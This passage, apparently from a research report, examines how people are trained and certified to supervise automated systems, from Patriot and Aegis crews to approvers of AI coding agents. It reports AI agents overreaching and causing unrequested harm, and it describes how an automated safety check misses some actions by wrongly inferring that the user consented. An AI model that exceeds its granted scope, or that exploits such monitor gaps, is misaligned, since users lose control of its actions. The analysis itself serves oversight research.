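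Novices achieved a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at the intermediate level and above. A verified success required firm evidence, such as code that passed its tests. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices achieved a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for differences in the type and value of the work, among other factors.

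Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate, so a working knowledge of the field seems to be enough to get most of it.

The study probably makes expertise look somewhat more important than it is. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and people who ask the agent to run tests may score higher on both. An easy session could also make the user look competent.

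A session could also count as a verified success even if nobody caught an error in it. For example, an agent can fix a bug and pass every test but leave a customer's password in a public file. Field knowledge probably helps people notice such errors, but this study did not test that.

Experts also give themselves more to check. In a typical expert session, each instruction led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from the agent, compared with five actions and 600 words in a novice session. An expert may be better at recognising a bad action but still miss more of them, because the agent does more between instructions.

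## What operators must be trained to do

Knowledge of the field helps people direct an AI agent, but approvers also need to know when the agent is likely to be wrong. The US Army had a similar problem with its Patriot crews. After the shootdowns of 2003, a board of inquiry criticised their training for emphasising "rote drills" over "high-level judgment". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent the next few years working out what the crews should have learned.

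### Why supervising can take more skill than operating

Hawley calls it a common myth that people need less expertise as a machine becomes more automated. An air defence operator working by hand has to decide whether an object on the radar is an aircraft or a missile, while a Patriot operator has to decide whether to believe the computer's classification. Judging that classification takes the same knowledge of aircraft and missiles, plus an understanding of how the computer classifies objects, what can cause it to make mistakes and which other information would reveal them.

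These skills are also harder to learn, because an automated system does the simple jobs that beginners would otherwise practise on. In their 2006 report on training, Hawley and colleagues left open whether crews should first learn on less automated equipment.

They also cited the psychologist Gary Klein's warning that when software filters information, it can hide the cues experts rely on, keep beginners from ever learning them, and get new users into the habit of waiting for the machine's answer. An AI agent that shows only a summary of its work could have the same effects.

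### The trouble with rote drills

Drills suit jobs with steps in a fixed order, such as packing up a Patriot battery and setting it up somewhere else. In an air battle, each action depends on what has just happened, and several sequences can lead to the same good result. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Army taught both kinds of work in much the same way.

The board of inquiry had called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The standard was limited partly because it consisted of separate tasks. A trainee could pass every task and still be what Hawley and colleagues called "clueless" about how to fight the air battle. Similarly, an approver could show that they know how to open a prompt, expand the command and reject it, but still not know which commands to reject.

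Drills also shape how people make decisions. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) uses Klein's account of how experts decide under time pressure. Experts notice cues, recognise a pattern they have seen before, recall what they did then, and briefly imagine how the same action would turn out this time. Military textbooks instead recommend listing the options and scoring each one.

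Deciding by recognizing patterns is fast, but it works only if the expert knows the right patterns. If every missile symbol in a crew's drills stands for a real missile, the crew will probably mistake a false symbol for a real missile. Klein and a colleague, Pierce, coined "experiosclerosis" to describe crews that believe they are ready for combat because they are good at the routines.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

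Hawley and colleagues recommended training crews in two stages. Crews first develop routine expertise, the ability to handle situations that are what they appear to be. They then develop adaptive expertise, the ability to handle situations that the drills did not cover, which depends on noticing that a situation is out of the ordinary and that the usual response may be wrong. The routine skills come first because crews can hardly question the computer's classification while they are still working out which switch to press.

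Both stages start with an analysis of the job. Instructors list what operators have to do and decide, break this down into skills, and write simulated battles, called scenarios, that require those skills. They then set a standard for acceptable performance and diagnose what went wrong when a crew falls short. For example, if crews must learn to recognise a false missile track, a scenario has to include one and the information that would expose it, such as the target's speed. The standard might be that the crew checks the speed before firing.

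The analysis has to describe the current job. Patriot's designers built it to shoot down aircraft, but the Army later used it mainly against ballistic missiles, which changed what its operators had to decide. Hawley and colleagues report that the Defense Science Board called the Army's habit of neglecting such analyses an "original sin" that caused trouble throughout a system's use.

Practice without feedback teaches little, so trainees need an expert to tell them promptly whether a decision was right and why, and then a chance to try again. Hawley and colleagues saw many units run simulated battles without close supervision, and compared this to free play. They also criticised training that protects people from mistakes, because crews learn from failure as well as success.

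People who use AI may find it hard to supply this feedback for themselves. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a study in which 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using an AI system. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same rated the AI as less influential than both of these groups did. The students seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made their diagnoses more accurate.

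### When a surprise becomes routine

The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", events that nobody had told them to expect. Hawley and colleagues agreed, but warned that adding the events of 2003 to the scenarios would not be enough. Once instructors have used a surprise several times, crews learn the correct response to it but don't get better at noticing new faults.

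Whole scenarios also stop teaching trainees much after about three uses with the same group, according to Hawley and Mares, because trainees recognise the scenario and start trying to beat it.

The Army's later experience fits this warning. Crews that had trained on incidents like those of 2003 still made similar mistakes when tests departed from the script.

Instructors can keep exercises surprising for longer by varying the surprises. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes simulated battles for units about to deploy. The people running the simulation listened to the crews' radio conversations and changed the scenario in response. Teaching what different surprises have in common also helps. A false missile track and a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter look different on the screen,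 but in both cases the crew needs evidence independent of the computer's classification.

The same applies to seeded tests for people who approve an AI agent's actions. If the planted command always deletes a folder, approvers will learn to look for deletions and may still miss a command that sends a confidential file to the wrong person.

### Learning when to trust the system

Crews also need to know how far to trust the computer. A general warning that it makes mistakes has limited use, because it may only make them more suspicious of everything. A Patriot crew that hesitates over every reported missile may let a real one through.

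Hawley and colleagues instead recommend situation-specific trust: relying on a system where it works well and questioning it where it is known to fail. A crew that knew about the false tracks caused by neighbouring radars in 2003 could have checked missile tracks more carefully when another battery's radar was nearby and acted on them more readily when none was. This kind of trust can raise the catch rate while causing fewer false rejections than general suspicion, because operators make the extra checks where errors are more likely.

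Operators need to know how reliable the system is, why it fails, and which circumstances make failure more likely. The developers therefore have to look for the system's weaknesses and disclose them. The Army had not given its Patriot crews this information before the war. Makers of AI agents face an added difficulty because a new version of a model may fail in different situations from the old one.

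Research that Hawley and colleagues cite suggests that people can work with imperfect automation if somebody warns them where and why it goes wrong, and that automation is worse than none if it is right less than 75% of the time. The failures of the most reliable systems are the hardest to learn about, because a trainee may use such a system for a month and never see it fail unless an instructor arranges a failure.

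Hawley and colleagues were unsure whether even well-prepared operators could make these distinctions in combat, and called for more research.

### The lesson of the Vincennes

The US Navy had faced similar questions after its cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship had Aegis, an automated combat system comparable to Patriot. According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy spent more than ten years on research and concluded that the quality of decisions in such situations depends mainly on situation awareness, which depends on expertise. Better displays can help an expert, but they cannot make up for an operator's failure to understand what they show.

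The Navy also concluded that Aegis operators needed practice adapting to ambiguous situations, and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 illustrates the need for team training, because nobody brought together the facts that would have shown that the track was false.

Airlines and air forces teach this kind of teamwork through crew resource management, which covers how crew members share information, divide up work and back each other up. Hawley and Mares cite an Army aviation study in which training in crew coordination worked as well as keeping crews together. This matters for organisations that change staff often, as the Army does. Many people who approve an AI agent's actions have no crew, so nobody else can notice what they miss.

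### How long preparation takes

In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues compared the preparation of US Patriot crews with that of Israeli Patriot officers and of US en route air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft between airports.

| Job | Preparation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 4 months of Patriot courses, then as little as 4 months in a unit | About 8 months |
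| US Patriot tactical control assistant | Nearly 5 months of courses, more than half on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | Courses alternating with service as an assistant and then as a junior officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice | 28 to 40 months |

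These are estimates from around 2005, and the US Patriot figures come from conversations with experts. Training for the US crews appears to have changed little since then. Graves and colleagues, whose project ran from 2014 to 2016, reported a 20-week course for enlisted operators. New lieutenants had 12 weeks of air defence training, only part of it on Patriot, because most went to other kinds of unit. In one unit, a private regularly served as tactical control assistant, a job that normally goes to a sergeant. The Israeli and air traffic control programmes may have changed since 2005.

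The gap between the Israeli and US officers partly reflects different careers. Israeli officers served as assistants first, so their 31 months include preparation for two jobs, while a US officer could go straight into the senior position. Even so, the Israeli officers with authority to fire had spent much longer around the system. The comparison includes no results, such as how often each country's crews misidentified aircraft, so it does not show that the longer programmes produced better decisions. Hawley and colleagues said that neither comparison group necessarily had the right answer.

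They also cited the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert at any complex activity. Norman equated this with two years of full-time work, though that would take 48 hours a week without a holiday. Other researchers they cited put the figure at 10,000 hours, though it depends on what counts as an expert.

Psychologists have since disputed the research behind such figures, arguing that hours of practice explain only part of the difference between good and poor performers, and that some people need far more practice than others to reach the same standard. The length of the Israeli and air traffic control programmes does not confirm the 5,000-hour figure either, because trainees can spend many hours of each month on other duties.

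A more useful recommendation in the 2006 report, unaffected by the dispute, was to let trainees finish when they reach the required standard. If the Army fixes a course's length in advance, slower learners will leave without some of the skills.

### What training has been shown to change

The Patriot unit that missed its performance goals in 2006 had completed its training events. According to Hawley, the unit concentrated on getting through the events, spent too little time on air battles, and had inadequate standards and feedback. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The episode shows that completing training events is a poor measure of skill. It is unclear how much the unit would have gained from better training, because there was no better-trained unit to compare it with.

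Graves and colleagues tried to teach the missing skills directly. Their trainer has five computer modules that present still pictures of a radar screen during a fictional war. Users decide what to do, such as which of several approaching aircraft to deal with first, and select the facts that influenced them. The program then compares their answers with those of experienced Patriot specialists. The training gets harder and gives less help as users progress.

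Twenty soldiers, most of them tactical control assistants, tried the modules in a single session, taking an average of two hours and 13 minutes. Fifteen of them had said beforehand that their unit's training often or always focused on remembering and understanding procedures. Their average score fell from 76% in the first module to 64% in the second and to between 42% and 53% in the last three. The scores probably fell because the problems got harder, so they do not show whether the soldiers learned anything.

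The evidence of improvement is self-reported. Eighteen soldiers rated their skills before and after the training on a scale from 0 to 7. The ratings rose in all 11 areas, six of them by a statistically significant amount. The rating for setting priorities, for instance, rose from 3.9 to 4.9. The rating for dealing with wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to the shootdowns of 2003, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, which was just short of statistically significant.

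Graves and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test whether the soldiers made better decisions on a real Patriot system. People who have just spent two hours on a course may also overestimate what they gained from it. The study does suggest that instructors can use inexpensive equipment to practise judgement with crews, since 18 of the 20 soldiers found the scenarios realistic even though the program ran on a laptop and did not imitate the Patriot controls.

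It also exposed a problem with treating experts' answers as the correct ones. Some soldiers disagreed with the specialists, in one case because their own battery followed different procedures. Anyone who trains approvers for AI agents will face the same problem. For example, each organisation has its own rules on whether an agent may send a customer's file to an outside contractor, so a general course cannot supply all the right answers.

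*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that tested whether doctors trained in AI still follow bad advice from a language model. One group received only correct recommendations and the other received some erroneous ones. All the doctors could choose whether to consult the model. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and the group with some erroneous advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The rate of correct first-choice diagnoses was also 18.3 percentage points lower in the group with erroneous advice.

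The newsletter concludes that automation bias is not an education problem. The trial does not support this, because both groups had the training. It shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to bad advice, but untrained doctors might have done worse. Testing whether the training helps would require comparing trained doctors with an untrained group.

The most encouraging result is still that programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved halfway through a session, after brief feedback on their earlier solutions. But every programmer received the feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted until the next day.

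None of these studies assigned people to training or no training and then measured both how many bad actions they stopped and how many good ones they rejected. The case for training therefore rests more on general research into how people learn than on direct evidence about people who supervise machines.

### Can anyone be adequately trained?

Hawley himself came to doubt that training could solve the problem, and no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system. He thought people were very poor at staying alert and keeping track of the situation, and that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect them to do the job reliably. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which a person has to step in are also the hardest to train for.

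Some organisations perform reliably in dangerous and unpredictable conditions. Hawley's examples are air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their staff study near misses, expect errors and let the person with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank. But air traffic controllers get constant practice because they direct aircraft throughout their shifts, so their success is weaker evidence that people can reliably supervise a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

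It is better to define "adequately trained" by results, separately for each kind of decision. For example, an approver is adequately trained to judge database commands if they stop enough of the harmful ones under a normal workload without rejecting too many good ones. Perhaps nobody could meet such a standard for a Patriot missile launch with only seconds to decide. A developer whose agent waits for an answer is more likely to meet it, because they have time to open the file, look up the command or ask a colleague. They also don't have to stay alert for hours, so their training can concentrate on recognising bad actions.

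In 2017, Hawley did not oppose highly automated weapons, as long as their users accepted that the system makes mistakes, learned from experience when to trust it, and trained on difficult cases. His doubt remains strongest for failures nobody has foreseen. A test can include only the errors its designers thought of, so an approver who passes it may still miss a new kind of error.

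## How military crews are certified

Certification is a formal finding that a person or crew may do a job. It is based on tested performance because a soldier can finish a course without having learned the job. The finding means little unless crews can fail the test, a competent examiner decides the result, the certificate expires, and failing has consequences.

*Missile Defense Certification* (Biggs, 2008), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, explains the terms that US Strategic Command adopted in 2004 for missile defence units. People qualify by showing proficiency in a particular skill or area of knowledge. Certification is the final event, which approves qualified crews for real missions. Commanders then judge separately whether the whole unit is "mission ready", considering its equipment, staffing and leadership. In practice, certification was enough for the Army or the Navy to deploy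 a unit.

### The twelve Patriot gunnery tables

The Army tests its Patriot crews with twelve "gunnery tables", groups of tasks that get progressively harder. Hawley and Mares describe how one battalion organised them. The simulated air battles come from a library with 17 levels of difficulty.

| Tables | Who takes the test | Main tasks | Hardest battle | Deadline after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
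| I–IV (basic) | Individual soldiers | Set up, start and maintain the equipment; learn the console and procedures | Level 5 | 90 days |
| V–VIII (intermediate) | Crews | Move the battery, set it up again by day and fight an air battle | Level 11 | 180 days |
| IX–XII (advanced) | Crews | Do the same by night and fight a larger air battle | Level 16 | 270 days |

In Table I, the first of the basic tables, soldiers practise setting up the control van and radar and checking them for faults. Table II covers the switches and symbols on the console, and Table III covers the unit's procedures and the first simple battles. Table IV is the test, which also requires soldiers to inspect a five-ton truck and hold a licence to drive their equipment.

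From Table V onward, the crew works together, in simulated nuclear, biological or chemical conditions. Tables VII and XI rehearse the tests in Tables VIII and XII. According to Biggs, an intermediate battle lasts 45 to 60 minutes and includes enemy aircraft, ballistic missiles and equipment breakdowns.

Table VIII matters most, because a unit that passes it may deploy. DVIDS (2015), the US military's media distribution service, describes a battalion in Texas whose soldiers spent several weeks living and working in a mock deployment before they passed. The battalion's master evaluator said the certificate meant they were ready for a real mission anywhere in the world.

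To be certified, a battery needs at least two certified crews for the van that controls the missiles, five for the launchers, and others for the radar, power supply, communications mast and command post. It loses its certification if it falls below these numbers or if an equipment crew fails an evaluation. Crews must repeat Table VIII every 180 days until they pass Table XII, which they then repeat every year.

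The examiners are not fully independent. Soldiers usually take the basic tests within their own battery, under a missile maintenance officer from the brigade. For the later tables, the examiners come from the battery's chain of command, with help from sister units when they can spare people. Commanders who need a battery to be ready therefore have a say in whether it passes. Hawley and Mares wrote "No rubber rulers!" to warn units against lenient marking.

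### What the Patriot certificate left out

Five of the seven tasks in Table VIII are to survey a new site, pack up the battery, set it up again, reload the missiles and run a command post. The other two are to fight hostile aircraft and to fight ballistic missiles. The battalion's list for all twelve tables does not include recognising a friendly aircraft or a false missile track. Crews did have to process orders about the use of airspace, and some of the simulated battles may have included friendly aircraft, but the list has no standard for holding fire.

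The Army's 14 general measures for air defence engagements, which Biggs reproduces, have the same gap. They include how quickly a crew tracks and engages a target, what percentage of enemy aircraft get through and how many the crew destroys, but none counts the friendly aircraft that a crew fires on. The closest is a yes-or-no question about whether the crew followed the rules of engagement, and the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 could have answered yes. An examiner using these measures would learn how well a crew shoots, but not how often it stops a shot that it should stop.

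According to Hawley and Mares, Table VIII was the "limited standard" that the Army's board of inquiry criticised after the shootdowns. Experts they interviewed called it a "learners permit", and Hawley and Mares agreed that it shows only routine expertise. New soldiers officially left the Army's school certified at the Table IV standard, but unit trainers generally thought these soldiers fell short of it.

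Hawley and Mares still considered the twelve tables an excellent structure. They wanted commanders to check the quality of training and testing at each stage, continue training crews after Table XII, and stop treating certified crews as fully competent.

Israel certified its Patriot officers after at least 31 months of preparation, while the US battalion expected its crews to complete all twelve tables within nine months of arriving. The US Army's certificate allowed crews to go to war. An early certificate does no harm if it only allows a crew to start working under close supervision, as a learner's permit does for a driver.

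### How the Navy certifies Aegis ships

The Navy's cruisers and destroyers carry Aegis, its counterpart to Patriot. Each ship has to certify in about 20 mission areas, and Biggs describes the process for ballistic missile defence as it stood in 2008. It had four parts:

- **Proficiency:** the ship's own training team runs increasingly complex drills, and the examiners judge both the team and the sailors it is training.
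- **Personnel:** everyone on the watch team is qualified for their position, and the ship has graduates from at least 80% of the required schools.
- **Management:** the captain has signed the ship's battle orders, and the ship has a plan for replacing people over the next year.
- **Material:** the equipment passes a test of whether it works.

The examiners come from the Afloat Training Group, which trains and assesses ships for the command responsible for the surface fleet. The ship's immediate superior also sends a representative. This makes the Navy's examiners more independent than the Army's were, although the command that employs them must also supply the fleet with ready ships. A few months after certifying, a ship typically goes through a similar event to check that the crew has kept its skills. It must also take part in a missile defence exercise every quarter.

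Biggs was most interested in what each service did with the results. The Navy entered them in a database, where commanders could look up a ship's performance in a particular skill and follow trends across the fleet. Army examiners recorded more than 300 items on paper check sheets and had no shared database, so the Army could know that its batteries had passed without noticing that many had trouble with the same task.

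His comparison covers procedures and records, so it doesn't show that Navy crews made better decisions. Most of the Navy's scoring also depended on the examiner's judgement. Of the 239 items on its missile defence data sheet, only 17 were measured quantities.

Biggs also pointed out two limits of any such certificate. First, two certified units are not interchangeable, since one may have a technician with four years' experience where the other has a newcomer. Second, the Navy certifies each ship on its own. A ship normally goes on to advanced exercises with its strike group, the group of ships that accompanies an aircraft carrier, but the Navy can deploy it without those exercises if a mission is urgent. Biggs thought this quite likely, and gave the first missile defence destroyers, in 2004 and 2005, as an example.

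### Similar automation, different organisations

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the two services used Patriot and Aegis. The systems' automation is very similar. Aegis has equivalents of Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, and operators of both systems can also identify objects themselves.

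The Army and Navy made different choices about how to use Patriot and Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each object on the radar, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that doctrine and training favoured the machine's decisions in the Army and human decisions in the Navy.

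Their evidence about the Navy is more mixed than this suggests. They quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns sailors that their electronic identification equipment (IFF) may be faulty. If an aircraft does not reply to the IFF signal, the manual advises getting as many friendly aircraft as possible to the contact, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors who followed this advice would be sceptical of their equipment but could still shoot down a friendly aircraft because its transmitter was faulty.

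Relying on human judgement is also risky. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew misread the display and reported a descending military one. In 2003, by contrast, Patriot operators believed a computer that was wrong. An examiner testing whether a crew can be trusted with such a system therefore has to include cases where the computer is right and cases where it is wrong.

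The comparison cannot isolate the effect of certification, because the two services also differed in staffing, doctrine and the kind of fighting they expected. In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues did recommend that organisations and governments consider requiring users of automated systems to qualify, and to requalify when the technology changes. An Aegis cruiser shot down an American jet the following month.

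### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, which was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser fired at two US Navy F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other jet, so both crews survived.

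The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to a passage quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It had rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. The ship and the group had not practiced together much before then, either. One strike group official told investigators that he would have liked a joint exercise at sea longer than two days, according to Marine Corps Times. The exercise had left no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

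Some of the ship's equipment was also unreliable, even though its Aegis system had been through a major upgrade and was among the most modern in service, as TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* notes. The IFF equipment, which should have identified the jets as friendly, had failed intermittently in several ways, such as displaying old information or not matching an aircraft's reply to the track from other sensors. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem also affected its other Aegis ships.

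On the evening of 21 December, the strike group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg had not helped plan the attack, and the plan to defend the group against a response had not reached every unit. Link 16 was down for about three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, so commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to express concern.

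As the jets returned, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The watch in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights, also changed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. People on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as unknown, and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

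The crew of the first jet saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. About a minute later, a second missile headed for the other jet. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Gettysburg tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain could have ordered a ceasefire but did not do so for almost five minutes.

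### What the investigators blamed

The investigators put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain. His decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

The investigators concluded that watchstanders (the sailors on duty) across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but failed to give "formal forceful backup, as expected, trained on, and certified". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up or stepping in when a colleague, including a superior, is about to make a mistake. The investigators also thought that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, although he would have had only about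 a minute to realise what was happening and intervene.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. If the investigators were right, the Navy's preference for human decisions did not protect this crew from automation bias.

The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to too little training together, a lack of forceful backup and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. By leaving out the faulty equipment, it makes the crew look more responsible than the full investigation does. Navy officials told reporters that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives.

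### Does the case count against certification?

A senior Navy official told Breaking Defense that fleet commanders certify ships to deploy only if they have the people, training and equipment for the mission. If the Navy deploys only certified ships, every ship on deployment is certified, whether it shoots down a friendly aircraft or correctly holds its fire. The Gettysburg's certification is therefore not evidence that certification is useless. More than 30 US warships took part in this fighting, and Houthi forces tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times, so a single shootdown is also weak evidence of how often certified crews make mistakes.

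A better test would compare the later error rates of crews that did well in certification with those of crews that barely passed. Shootdowns are too rare for this, but the Navy could count misidentified aircraft in exercises. In 2008 the Navy had the database to do so, while the Army would have had to collect its paper check sheets first.

The finding about forceful backup is the hardest to reconcile with trust in certificates, because the watchstanders had certified in the skill that failed, and telling a captain about doubts doesn't require working IFF equipment. But people speak up only if they have doubts, and the new watch on the Gettysburg thought that its equipment was working and that every friendly aircraft had landed. Sailors who have hardly worked with the rest of the group are also less likely to notice that something is out of place.

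The best explanation is that the certificate was out of date, although it had not expired. Examiners had assessed the crew before the weeks of equipment trouble and separation from the strike group. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up from the state of the equipment and the group's proficiency. An expiry date would not have solved this, because even the Army's 180-day limit for Table VIII is four times as long as the 45 days in which the Gettysburg lost touch with its group.

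Table VIII, the test taken by the Patriot crews of 2003, had no task that required them to recognise a friendly aircraft. A crew could have passed it again on the day of a shootdown and still made the same mistake. Testing the crews more often would therefore not have helped, though a test that included this task might have. The Gettysburg's case was different because the Navy had certified its crew in the right skill, but the crew's circumstances had since changed.

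One remedy is to make certification depend on events as well as dates. The Army already does this in part, since a battery loses its certification as soon as it has too few certified crews. The Navy could treat a faulty IFF system similarly. It could hardly forbid a ship under attack to defend itself, but it could require the crew to confirm an unknown aircraft's identity from a second source before firing, if there is time. That would work only if the crew reported the fault and told the next watch about it, which did not happen on the Gettysburg.

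Retesting a whole crew after every change would be impractical. The Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea when it released the investigation, and Biggs argued that staff turnover is inevitable and that a unit should not lose its certification because of turnover alone. Examiners could instead retest only what has changed. A ship that has spent weeks away from its strike group could do a short air defence exercise with the other ships, and a crew with unreliable IFF could practise telling returning jets from missiles without it.

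## Which decisions should stay with a person

Preparing people to approve a machine's actions, and retesting them when conditions change, takes so much effort that it makes sense only for decisions that need a person, and most of an AI agent's individual actions may not need one.

### The argument for ending routine approval

The argument for replacing approval prompts with an automated check rests on three premises: people who face many prompts catch few bad actions, an automated check catches more, and the purpose of approval is to catch bad actions. Keeping both would help only if people caught much of what the check missed, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers they did not.

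Anthropic acted on this argument when it made automated review the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and began extending it to other products that October. According to Anthropic's current documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except at organisations that use the company's configuration for US health privacy law, where sessions still start in manual mode.

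Productivity was a motive as well as safety. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes), though these users may already have been more productive. For some customers, the realistic alternative to auto mode was no review at all. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were leading its engineers to turn off permission checks entirely.

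### Which people the evidence covers

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from people who had not been prepared to be approvers. They reasonably represent the typical users a default setting is meant for, but not a database administrator whose job includes approving changes. Anthropic made a similar distinction in March 2026, when it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

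An early version of the check stopped 83% of real cases in which an agent had overreached, so a careful approver would have to stop more than that to do better. The best group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment stopped 76% of bad requests, but they were untrained volunteers working on a different task. It is unknown whether trained approvers could exceed 83%, or keep it up over hundreds of prompts.

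### Which actions the tests covered

The second premise holds for the kinds of action that Anthropic tested. The check stopped 89% of the commands in the experiment with testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous. It caught 83% of real overreach, but in a sample of only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic tuned the check to catch overreach and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing of its models.

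Anthropic has since improved the check. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results from an outside test in *Shall We Approve?*. They ran auto mode with other companies' models on 682 programming tasks designed to tempt an agent into causing harm, and harm occurred in 14.8% of them. The rate fell to 10.0% when they replaced the built-in check with one that first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and examined the effects. These results may not carry over to Anthropic's own models. They also give little reason to bring back manual prompts, since a person who sees only the text of a command can't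 see its effects either. Wu and colleagues still recommend human review for high-stakes actions, alongside their own check.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking the agent to "clean up" a pull request does not clearly give it permission to overwrite the history of the code. The check has to infer whether the user meant to allow that, which the user already knows.

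### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

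Serious harm (severity 7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, though, and Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions:

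| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

In this invented example, auto mode has the lower rate among flagged sessions but causes more harm overall. The same would be true whenever the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That is possible because auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more opportunities to do something suspicious.

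The two groups of users probably also differed. In May and June, most people in auto mode had chosen it, and Anthropic had already advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice did their riskiest work with manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Many users had also saved rules that let commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in the manual group may have come from actions that nobody individually approved.

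The grading could also favour auto mode. The grading model had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, which is what the check most often gets wrong. If the check and the grader both treated the same vague request as permission, the check would allow the harmful action and the grader would not count it as unrequested.

The data therefore fit Anthropic's conclusion but are weak evidence for it. A better comparison would count the serious harm in all sessions of users who had never chosen a mode, just before and just after the default changed on 14 August.

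### Consent and responsibility

The third premise is incomplete, because approval also lets users consent to what the agent does and establishes who is responsible for it.

An action can be harmless and still not be what the user wanted. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted folders but did more than they were asked. Auto mode would not stop most of this, because file edits inside the project go ahead without a check. Skipping the check is reasonable for edits, which the user can inspect and undo later, but not for an email or a payment.

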